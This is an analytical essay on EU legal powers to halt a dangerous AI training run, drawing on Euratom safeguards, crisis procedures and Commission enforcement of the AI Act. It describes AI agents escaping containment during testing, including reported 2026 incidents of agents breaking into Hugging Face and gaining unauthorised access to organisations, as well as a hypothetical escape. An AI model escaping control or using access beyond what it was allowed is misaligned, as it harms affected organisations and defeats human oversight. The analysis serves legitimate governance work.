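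A government could not defeat the regulation merely by calling AI a security matter. The Court upheld the firearms ban, which had an obvious security motive. But the EU could not use Article 114 to tell an army or an intelligence service what AI to train, which is why the outline includes its sixth rule.

### A halt power instead of a moratorium

A moratorium would affect the hypothetical developer only if the regulation was in force when the developer's agents escaped, applied to runs already under way, and set a threshold that the developer's run exceeded. EU law generally allows new rules to apply to the future effects of something that began earlier, but the developer could ask for a transition period or compensation.

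The short-selling model fits the case better. Suppose the Parliament and the Council had amended the AI Act in advance to add the conditions in the right-hand column of the table. The Commission would notify countries A and B and consult the scientific panel. If neither government stopped the run, the Commission could order the developer in A and the operator in B to stop it for up to three months at a time. To do so, it would need evidence that the threat remained after the developer's claimed fix.

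The short-selling precedent doesn't fully cover an AI moratorium. ESMA's power was part of a set of rules that gave every national authority similar powers over short selling, and the Court relied on that context. An AI law would probably need a similar structure, in which each member state must have an authority that can stop a training run and the Commission acts as a last resort. That requirement would be useful anyway, because national emergency and police laws differ so much. A halt could also be a heavier burden than a short-selling ban, because a trader who can't sell short can still trade, while a small developer may not survive the end of its only large run.

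An AI law enforced by the AI Office would be easier to defend on one point. Part of the British case concerned *Meroni*, a 1958 ruling that limits the discretion EU institutions may delegate to other bodies. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, and the treaty allows legislators to give the Commission powers to implement laws. A separate European AI agency would have to stay within the *Meroni* limits, as ESMA did.

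### The fallback: Article 352

If the Court held that a moratorium was not an internal market measure, the remaining general power would be Article 352 TFEU. It allows the Council to act within existing EU policies when action is needed to attain one of the EU's objectives and the treaties have not provided the necessary powers. The Commission has to propose the measure, the Parliament has to consent, and the Council has to agree unanimously.

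Advocate General Jääskinen thought that ESMA's power should have rested on Article 352, which would have given the United Kingdom a veto, as U4Unity's *La Cour de Justice donne les moyens au législateur de l’UE* (2014) noted. Finding a treaty objective for a moratorium would not be hard, since the treaties mention security and the well-being of the EU's peoples. But Article 352 cannot be used to pursue foreign and security policy objectives, or to harmonise laws where the treaties forbid it. The Court also held in 1996 that the article's predecessor could not be used to widen the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the treaties.

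Politics would be the larger obstacle. Any government that hoped to attract AI investment could block the measure alone. Germany's representative could not vote for it until the German parliament had passed a law approving it, a requirement Germany introduced after a 2009 ruling by its constitutional court. Article 352 is therefore realistic only if an incident has frightened all 27 governments, and they would probably not need it then.

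### Who has asked for a moratorium?

The published arguments are mostly about national or worldwide bans, usually on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban it. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the UK bill, from the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Neither country is in the EU, so differences between their laws and those of the member states could not justify a law under Article 114.

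Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments in general should act now and not wait for another warning. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the UK's House of Lords, argues that companies will not stop by themselves because each fears its competitors. He adds that even the leading military powers have an interest in a pause, since they could lose control of their own weapons systems. He wants an international agreement, with the UK taking the lead. His argument supports a worldwide pause better than a European one, which would leave the main competitors free to continue.

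A ban on superintelligence would also be harder to write into EU law than a pause above a compute threshold. Nobody has built such a system, and developers would need to know in advance which projects were forbidden. A compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, but a company can work out whether a project will cross it.

The European Parliament has not asked for a moratorium. In 2023 more than 26,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Twelve MEPs working on the AI Act replied that parts of the letter were "unnecessarily alarmist" but agreed that the speed of progress needed political attention. They asked for rules on powerful models and a world summit (The Next Web, *EU lawmakers fear AI is moving too fast*). More recently, MEPs voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement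 on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The resolution does not bind the Commission.

National leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI and who often warns of its dangers. The leaders agreed only to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Commission reported that it now plans seven gigafactories and is mobilising about €30 billion for them.

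Only the Commission could propose a moratorium law, and its president has moved further from the idea since September. On 30 November von der Leyen said that Europe may be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She warned that a Europe dependent on foreign AI would be at the mercy of others. She could want both Europe to catch up and the leading American companies to slow down, but a pause on large training runs in Europe would hinder the first aim and do little to achieve the second.

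## What does Euratom show about European control of a technology?

A moratorium under Article 114 would have to qualify as an internal market measure. In nuclear energy, governments avoided that constraint by writing control powers into a separate treaty. The EU's six founding states signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957, on the same day as the treaty that became the TFEU. The Euratom Treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community, which is still legally separate from the EU but has the same members and institutions.

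The founders meant Euratom to promote nuclear energy rather than to restrain it. Article 1 of the treaty refers to the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Jean Monnet, one of the architects of European integration, preferred Euratom to the general economic community that the states founded alongside it, according to Wolf in *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*. He thought nuclear energy would solve Europe's energy supply problems. The governments therefore accepted controls as part of a project they expected to gain from.

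### Inspectors and sanctions

Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) make the Commission responsible for *safeguards*, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, for example to build a bomb. Operators have to declare the basic technical features of their installations and keep records that account for all their material.

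Commission inspectors "at all times have access to all places and data and to all persons" whose work involves nuclear material, as far as the checks require it. The Commission consults a state once, before an inspector's first assignment there. National officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them. If somebody refuses entry, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must rule within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order first and get the President's approval afterwards. In either case, the national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

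When inspectors find a breach, the Commission can set the member state a deadline for ending it and, if the state misses the deadline, go straight to the Court. It can also punish the company directly. Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board, chosen jointly by the Commission and the state with jurisdiction over the company;
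- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

Withdrawing all the material would in effect halt a reactor or fuel factory, because neither can run without it. But the Commission can do this only for a breach of the safeguards rules, and Article 84 limits these powers to the purposes of the safeguards chapter. A company that keeps perfect accounts of its nuclear material but runs its reactor dangerously has not broken those rules. The treaty's health chapter covers radiation, and Article 38 lets the Commission, in urgent cases, order a state to prevent a breach of the radiation limits. The state's government would then have to deal with the reactor.

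A court challenge to an Article 83 sanction also helps a company more than is usual in EU law, because it automatically suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

### The Lingen case

The Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany. The *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how workers left a pallet with about 147 kg of enriched uranium outside, next to a store of empty containers. Three days later another employee found radiation labels on the containers, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels saying "empty". The uranium travelled by lorry to Luxembourg and by air to Seattle, and reached ANF's American parent company on 15 May. The parent found it in a routine radiation check, and until then ANF had not noticed that anything was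 missing.

The company told the Commission the next day. Nobody had stolen anything, and both sides agreed there had been no radiation risk. The Commission accepted that the mistake was unintentional, but it considered a warning too mild for an undeclared export of material that somebody could have enriched further. On 1 August it placed the company under administration for four months.

The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff, but the Commission limited their task to rewriting and supervising the company's safeguards procedures. The company's own managers kept running the factory, whereas the German trustees who later ran Russian-owned energy companies also controlled the shareholders' votes.

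ANF sued on 6 October. It said that a Lower Saxony state ministry had visited the plant on 29 May and ordered tighter security, and that ANF had added checks of its own. It argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. But it did not object to the administrators staying until the end of their term, so the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) of 7 December required immediate enforcement. The administration ended two weeks later. The final judgment, the European Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), came on 21 January 1993 and seems to have left the sanction standing.

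The case shows that the Commission can put outsiders in charge of part of a private company for carelessness, without proving harm or intent. The procedure was slow. The administrators started work more than three months after ANF reported its mistake, although the company was cooperating and nobody disputed the facts.

The Commission still uses Article 83, but mostly for warnings. In *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021*, it warned a Portuguese research centre that had failed to keep reliable accounts of its nuclear material.

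### Who owns the material

Under Article 86 of the treaty, the Community owns all *special fissile materials* in civil use, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. As CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* recounts, France and Germany argued over this rule until the six governments agreed in Paris in February 1957 that the Community would own only these materials and not, for example, uranium ore.

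Article 87 gives companies an unlimited right to use and consume material they have properly acquired, as long as they follow the treaty's rules. Although the Community owns the fuel in a power station, it could take that fuel back only after a breach of those rules and an Article 83 decision.

Euratom's Supply Agency has a right of first purchase over nuclear material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, power companies usually negotiate their own contracts and the Agency countersigns them. Anyone affected by the Agency's decisions can complain to the Commission, which must answer within a month, according to a court summary on the legal database Lexploria. The Court limited the Agency's monopoly in 2006, when it sided with France against the Commission. It held that enriching uranium for foreign customers counts as processing,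 so the companies only have to notify the Agency.

### Where Euratom's control stops

The safeguards do not cover material that is being specially processed for defence or that is stored at a military site under an operational plan. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2005), the Court went further and held that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether, according to a summary by InforMEA, an environmental law database. Britain had not told the Commission how it would dispose of radioactive waste from a military reactor it was dismantling in London. One of the Court's reasons was that the treaty has no procedure for protecting defence secrets, which suggested that its drafters had never meant it to apply to defence.

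Even for civil sites, the Commission has struggled when the opponent was a government. At Sellafield in north-west England, inspectors could not properly check the contents of B30, an old storage pond for radioactive waste. In 2004 the Commission set Britain a deadline and, when it judged the reply inadequate, announced that it would go to court. According to The Irish Times' *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*, the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said the British plan had "no clear timetable, no detail" and no money.

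Six years later the Commission had still not filed the case, according to *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (Grunwald 2010). Grunwald was a senior lawyer at the Commission and had represented it against ANF. In 2006 the Commission also warned the site's operator over its accounting, without finding that any material was missing. The operator sued, and the court closed that lawsuit after the Commission repealed the warning in 2009.

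Euratom has also never decided whether a country may have nuclear power. Austria prohibits nuclear power stations by law and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from them. In 2001 the region of Upper Austria asked an Austrian court to stop radiation, or the risk of it, from Temelín, a Czech power station about 60 km from farmland the region owned. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that Austrian law could not allow such lawsuits against authorised plants in other member states while barring them against authorised plants in Austria. Wolf doubts that the Court should have so readily rejected public health as a justification for this difference. In the hypothetical AI case, a court order in country A against a data centre in country B would face a similar objection if A's law treated its own data centres more leniently.

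Europe did force some reactors to close, but it did so through negotiations over EU membership. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to shut Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining. The EU had this bargaining power because they were not yet members.

### Uranium and model weights

| Feature | Nuclear energy under Euratom | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can count | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Chips, but not copies of a model |
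| What a loss looks like | Material is missing from the store | The original file is still there |
| Sites | Licensed plants, hard to hide or move | Large data centres, but weights can be stored almost anywhere |
| Owners | Largely states and state-backed companies in the early decades | Private companies, mostly foreign |
| Legal basis | A founding treaty that every member state ratified | An ordinary law that the Council can adopt by majority |
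| Military use | Governments can keep separate stocks | The same model can serve soldiers and civilians |

The most important difference is in how officials would discover a loss. At Lingen, they could establish which three boxes had left the factory, and the seals showed that nobody had opened them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If an employee copied it, an inspector who counted files the next morning would find nothing missing and would have to rely on access logs, which the developer controls. A developer that handed over its weights could also have kept a copy, whereas a company has no nuclear material left once it is withdrawn.

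Chips are much closer to uranium because they are physical, expensive and traceable to a few manufacturers, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An inspector could count the chips in a data centre but would also need records of the large computing jobs, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a bank's customer service.

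### Who wants a nuclear model for AI?

No EU institution or government seems to have proposed a Euratom for AI. Most proposals are modelled instead on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites worldwide. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need a similar body with power to inspect systems and restrict their use. The European Parliament's resolution on an AI agreement also follows an international model, nuclear non-proliferation.

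Euratom is a more relevant precedent than the IAEA for a power to stop projects, because it lets the Commission give orders directly to companies. The IAEA inspects countries under agreements with their governments and cannot punish a company.

In June 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, responded to the IAEA proposals by arguing that the nuclear model would not work for AI, partly because officials can define and trace nuclear materials far more easily than AI. This is a strong objection to copying the rules on nuclear material, but a weaker one to copying the inspectors' right of entry or the power to appoint an administrator, since neither depends on counting material.

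The political objection is harder to answer. An AI treaty signed in 2027 could become as hard to change as Euratom, and AI develops much faster than nuclear engineering. Wolf reports that some observers call Euratom the "failed Community" because governments have disagreed so strongly about nuclear energy that they have never amended the treaty in substance. The Parliament still has only a right to be consulted on most decisions. When the governments signed the Lisbon Treaty, five of them, including Germany and Austria, called for a conference to update Euratom, but it does not seem to have met.

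The Commission can update Euratom's detailed reporting rules by regulation, with the Council's approval. The current version, in force since July 2025, replaced one from 2005. The European Commission (2025) said that technological progress had gradually made the old rules less effective. Under the new rules, companies that hold small amounts of material face lighter requirements, and the designers of some complex plants must plan for inspections from the start. Both ideas would suit AI, since a small developer needs little supervision and adding access for inspectors is easier before a data centre opens.

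### What ordinary EU law could copy

An ordinary law under Article 114 could probably copy much of Euratom's safeguards chapter, if it met that article's conditions. It could make developers declare large training runs, keep logs and admit inspectors. The AI Act already lets the AI Office inspect the companies behind some AI systems, so the Parliament and the Council could extend this power to models and data centres.

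Temporary administration also seems possible. A 2014 directive on failing banks, which rests on Article 114, requires member states to let supervisors appoint temporary administrators. The European Central Bank appointed three at the Italian bank Carige in January 2019. An AI law could do something similar for a developer that had seriously breached its safety duties, and could leave out Euratom's rule that a lawsuit suspends the sanction.

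Other parts of Euratom's system would probably need a treaty. Euratom lets the Commission take a disobedient government straight to the Court, but the TFEU lays down a slower procedure that ordinary laws cannot change. Ordinary laws could not introduce the President's three-day rulings either, because the treaties determine what the Court may hear. Public ownership of all frontier models, or an agency with a monopoly on buying AI chips, would break so sharply with the internal market that ordinary legislation would hardly be enough.

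A treaty could also reduce the conflict over national security. Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty lists the articles of the EU treaties that apply to Euratom, and the national security clause in Article 4(2) TEU is not among them. A government that wants to keep out Euratom inspectors therefore cannot rely on that clause's broader wording and has to show that the site is military. Any ordinary EU law on AI would remain subject to the clause.

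If any of the 27 member states would not ratify such a change, a smaller group could sign its own treaty, as the eurozone countries did for their rescue fund. In *Pringle* the Court allowed them to give the Commission tasks under that treaty, but noted that these tasks gave it no power to make its own decisions. A group that wanted a body with the power to order AI companies to stop would therefore probably have to create one, and that body's orders would still have to comply with EU law.

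### The hypothetical case under Euratom's rules

If a treaty had already applied Euratom's rules to the hypothetical developer, Commission inspectors could enter its offices in country A and the data centre in country B on the same day, read the logs and question the engineers. If the operator in B refused, the Commission could order the inspection at once, and B's authorities would have to give the inspectors access. The Commission could find out what had happened much faster than it can under the AI Act.

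Stopping the run would take longer. The agents' escape would have to breach a rule, such as a duty to contain models during tests. The Commission would also have to agree with A on an administrator, and B would have no say in the choice. The developer could then suspend the administration by suing, and the Commission would have to ask the Court to order its immediate enforcement. At Lingen that took about three weeks from the Commission's formal request, even though the company did not object.

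## Who could act fastest in a crisis?

Euratom's administrators arrived at Lingen more than three months after the company reported its own mistake. The delay did no harm because the uranium was already back with the company's American parent. But a halt that took three months would probably be useless if agents were copying a model's weights to outside servers. An authority therefore needs speed as well as the legal power to act, and the bodies the EU would call on first in an emergency cannot give orders to companies.

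### The EU's crisis bodies

The Council set up the Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements (IPCR) in 2013 to help governments and EU institutions react together. They have three stages:

- **Monitoring.** Officials post what they know on a shared web platform.
- **Information-sharing.** The Commission and the EU's diplomatic service write regular joint reports for all the governments.
- **Full activation.** The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency also calls meetings at short notice, where governments, institutions and experts prepare proposals for the Council.

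The presidency normally decides when to move up a stage. In the pandemic it began information-sharing on 28 January 2020 and moved to full activation on 2 March, a week after Italy adopted the decree-law on which it based its closures. Full activation creates no new legal power. Even if all the participants agreed that a data centre should go offline, the Council would still need a treaty article that allowed it to order this, or the host country would have to act under its own law.

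The EU has a more specialised plan for cyberattacks, the cyber crisis blueprint, which the Council adopted in June 2025 as a non-binding recommendation. It describes how two existing networks should work with each other and with ministers. National incident response teams share technical traces of an attack through the CSIRTs network. The heads of the national cyber crisis authorities meet in EU-CyCLONe, where they assess the damage and prepare decisions for their governments. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, staffs both networks. In *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management*, ENISA valued the blueprint mainly for clarifying how the many organisations involved deal with one another.

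These networks would probably be the first to notice an escaped AI agent, because its victims would report an intrusion before anyone knew the cause. How well the networks would work is uncertain. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) reports that the agency's 2026 assessment gave the national response teams an average of 54.76 points out of 100 and found that the EU still lacked a shared, complete and timely picture of a crisis.

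NIS2, the directive behind EU-CyCLONe, gives national authorities, rather than EU-CyCLONe, the power to issue binding orders. They can instruct a data centre operator to take specific measures to prevent or remedy a security incident. An order to isolate the developer's machines would fit this power well if escaped agents had attacked the operator's own systems, but less well if they had attacked only outsiders. For cloud and data centre companies, the responsible authority is the one in the country of their main EU establishment. In the hypothetical case, that might not be country B, where the machines are.

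Civil protection provides relief. An emergency centre in Brussels passes an affected country's request for help to the other governments, which decide what to offer, and the Commission can add equipment from an EU-funded reserve. If AI agents had shut down hospitals, other countries could send generators and medical teams within days, but this would not stop the training run.

### Solidarity and mutual defence

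Article 222 TFEU, the solidarity clause, requires the EU and its member states to act together if a member state is the target of a terrorist attack or the victim of a natural or man-made disaster. A 2014 Council decision defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. A serious AI accident could count.

Only the political authorities of the affected country can ask for help after a disaster. They must first use the national and EU means already available and conclude that the crisis clearly overwhelms them. They send the request to the Council presidency, and the IPCR is then fully activated.

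The solidarity clause, Article 222, has the EU use its existing powers and gives it no new ones. Suppose the model in country B had crippled country A's hospitals and A invoked the clause. B would have to help, but a declaration attached to the treaties lets each government choose the most suitable way to help. B could therefore send engineers to A and leave the developer's machines running. No government seems to have invoked the clause, even during the pandemic.

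France could have invoked the solidarity clause in Article 222 TFEU after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, but it chose Article 42(7) TEU instead. Under that article, if a member state is the victim of armed aggression on its territory, the others must help "by all the means in their power". France invoked it on 17 November, four days after the attacks, and then agreed the help with each government separately. Germany, for example, sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the campaign against Islamic State. The EU institutions played little part. France seems to be the only country that has formally invoked the article.

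A developer's loss of control would not meet this trigger, just as it would not trigger Germany's state of defence. Article 42(7) could apply if a foreign state had directed the agents, and the help might include switching off machines that the attackers were using in another member state. The government there would still need a power in its own law to switch them off, because the article creates a duty only between states.

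### How long the precedents took

Other laws produced the binding measures of recent years. The table counts the days from the event or announcement that set officials moving.

| Measure | Start of the clock | Took effect | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | Second fatal crash, 10 March 2019 | 12 March 2019 | 2 days |
| Germany's trusteeship over Gazprom Germania | Gazprom announces that it has given up the company, 1 April 2022 | 4 April 2022 | 3 days |
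| EU ban on the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik | Von der Leyen announces it, 27 February 2022 | 2 March 2022 | 3 days |
| Spain's shutdown | WHO declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 14 March (shops and bars); 30 March (most other non-essential work) | 3 and 19 days |
| EU ban on returning Russian assets | Commission proposal, 3 December 2025 | Adopted 12 December 2025 | 9 days |
| Italy's closure of industry | Discovery of the first local outbreak, 21 February 2020 | 23 March 2020 | 31 days |
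| EU gas savings | Gazprom cuts deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline, 14 June 2022 | 9 August 2022 | 56 days |
| Germany's trusteeship over Rosneft Deutschland | EU oil embargo, 3 June 2022 | 16 September 2022 | 105 days |
| IMERA emergency mode | No known activation | | No precedent |
| Article 93 of the AI Act | First information requests to model providers, 29 August 2026 | No public measure by early December 2026 | Over 3 months |

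Deciding when a crisis began is partly a matter of judgment, especially for an epidemic, so small differences in response time mean little. The national measures were not always quick. Italy took a month to close its factories, and Germany took more than three months to take over Rosneft's subsidiaries. Both governments spent most of that time deciding whether such a drastic step was necessary. Italy's and Spain's closures took effect the day after the decision.

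The EU takes longer over the decision itself. The Commission proposed the gas regulation on 20 July 2022, five weeks after Gazprom's cut, and the Council adopted it on 5 August. For both this measure and the ban on returning Russian assets, the Council used a written procedure, in which governments vote without meeting. The nine days for the Russian assets ban are probably close to the minimum for an Article 122 measure. That figure also makes the Council look faster than it was, because governments had been arguing about the money for months before the Commission proposed the ban.

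IMERA's emergency mode also needs a Commission proposal and a Council vote, so activating it would hardly be faster than those two measures.

Two EU measures were as fast as any government's. One was the ban on RT and Sputnik, which made cable companies and internet platforms throughout the EU stop carrying the channels three days after von der Leyen announced it. But the Council adopted the ban as a foreign policy sanction, which requires unanimity and a foreign policy purpose. Such a sanction could not easily be used against a European company that had lost control of its own product.

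The grounding of the 737 MAX is the better comparison, because officials feared a defect in a product and did not yet understand it. Britain, France and Germany closed their airspace to the plane on 12 March 2019, and the EU's aviation safety agency grounded it across the EU only a few hours later, that evening. The agency could act so quickly because EU law already allowed it to suspend flights by itself, without a proposal or a vote. Nobody at EU level has a similar power over AI training.

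### After the attack on Hugging Face

The closest thing to a live test was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model providers did not begin until 2 August.

On 29 August, 44 days after the disclosure, the AI Office sent its first binding information requests (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered safety practices in general, namely model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

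The questions about the incidents themselves came later, though reports disagree on when. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on 14 October, the day Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, and reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also says the Commission approached both firms in October.

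Virkkunen's account differs. She told Portuguese journalists that the companies had answered the general requests and that the AI Office had sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The topics she mentioned in Dublin match those of the August requests, so the October reports may have treated the two rounds as one. If she is right, the Commission took almost four months after the disclosure to use its binding powers to ask about the attack.

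The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing them. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, and Bloomberg added that the proceedings could worsen relations with Washington.

One cause of the delay was that the Commission did not know enough. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports that the AI Act requires, but that these gave no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they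 comply with the Act, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious disruption. These deadlines do not help when the provider has not noticed an escape.

The other cause was doubt about whether the Act applied, since the agents were being tested when they escaped. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it did with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. Bloomberg's sources argued more narrowly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

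The official's reading would help the Commission in the hypothetical case, because those agents also escaped. The Commission would have to show that sending data to a few outside servers had affected the EU market, and the developer could answer that a leak does not turn an unfinished model into a product.

These months are not a fair measure of how fast the Commission can act in an emergency. The attack was over before Hugging Face made it public, so there was nothing left to stop, and the new enforcement powers were only a few weeks old when the first requests went out. No national authority in the EU seems to have taken public action of its own over the attack. Virkkunen mentioned investigations by several American states.

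On 1 December, after a meeting of telecoms ministers, Virkkunen went further, saying that providers may not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would use its enforcement powers in full, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Her statement suggests a duty to halt, whereas the AI Act itself only requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Her wording is much closer to the Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

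OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. A company that kept this promise could stop a run within minutes, faster than any authority. But the company makes the judgement itself, and in the hypothetical case the developer has already decided to carry on. To overrule it, the Commission would have to use Article 93, with the delays and doubts that involves.

### The American order of June

A US Commerce Department order of Friday 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw two models everywhere, including in Europe. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), the Commission said it was assessing the effect on European users and that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Virkkunen called on Washington to cooperate, according to APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*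 (2026). Mondaq noted that European users had received no warning and had no way to appeal.

The Commission published its fuller response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 7 July. By then Washington had lifted the restrictions, after more than two weeks. ENISA and some European authorities had also gained limited access to one of the models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, after intense lobbying by Brussels, Euronews reported. The EU had no legal means of demanding that access.

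In the plan, the Commission committed to writing, with ENISA, a "European Blueprint" for access to AI with advanced hacking skills. This is separate from the 2025 cyber crisis blueprint. The new blueprint should include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws such a model. dpa-AFX's *EU soll besser auf KI-Sperren reagieren* described these as concrete emergency measures due by the end of the year.

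The Commission does not seem to have published the Blueprint and its contingency measures by early December 2026, and its own deadline is the end of the month. The measures will be guidance, since the plan says the Blueprint will not impose new obligations on providers. The Commission also intends to explore buying access to models jointly with member states, which would only be possible if the provider is allowed to sell it.

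The contingency plan's wording covers withdrawal by a provider or a non-EU authority but does not mention a halt ordered inside the EU. If country B shut down a European model that hospitals in other countries used to defend their networks, those hospitals would lose the model as abruptly as Anthropic's customers did, and the Blueprint as announced would not help them.

Another part of the plan, an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, might do more to speed up a European halt. The Commission expects this capacity to be operational in 2027. Most organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so a European government that needed an independent opinion on a dangerous model within two days would probably have to ask an American or British organisation.

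### Speed against reach

Washington's order took effect quickly and worldwide because it went to an American company that controlled every copy of its models. In the hypothetical case, Country A is in a similar position because its courts can reach the developer's managers no matter where the machines are. Country B's order would cover only its own territory, but B could enforce it physically even if the managers refused to cooperate.

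If the evidence reached both governments one morning and both had suitable police laws, B could order the operator to disconnect the rented machines that day, and A could forbid the developer to restart the run elsewhere. Officials would need several hours to find out which machines were involved. Meanwhile, the national response teams could warn their counterparts in the other 25 countries to look for the agents and for copies of the weights. That warning would be the EU crisis bodies' most valuable contribution in the first days.

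If the Commission proposed an Article 122 regulation on the same Monday, the Council might adopt it by the middle of the following week, judging by the Russian assets case, or about a week after that, judging by the gas regulation. The regulation would probably be unlawful because so little damage had been done. Meanwhile, Country A could argue that its own order was necessary because no EU measure yet protected anyone.

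An EU measure becomes more attractive as the model spreads to more countries. If copies were running in ten member states, each government would have to find a power in its own law to stop them, and some, like Spain's, have emergency powers that begin only after the damage. One slow or unwilling government would be enough for the developer, or whoever had the copies, to keep the model running. An EU regulation would bind companies in all 27 countries on the same day, although national officials would still have to enforce it.

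The delay also matters less if national orders are already in place. Country B's own halt would not need to last for months if the Council was likely to replace it within weeks, and a short order is easier to defend in court. If the Council then voted against a halt, B could keep its order only as long as it could show that the danger remained.
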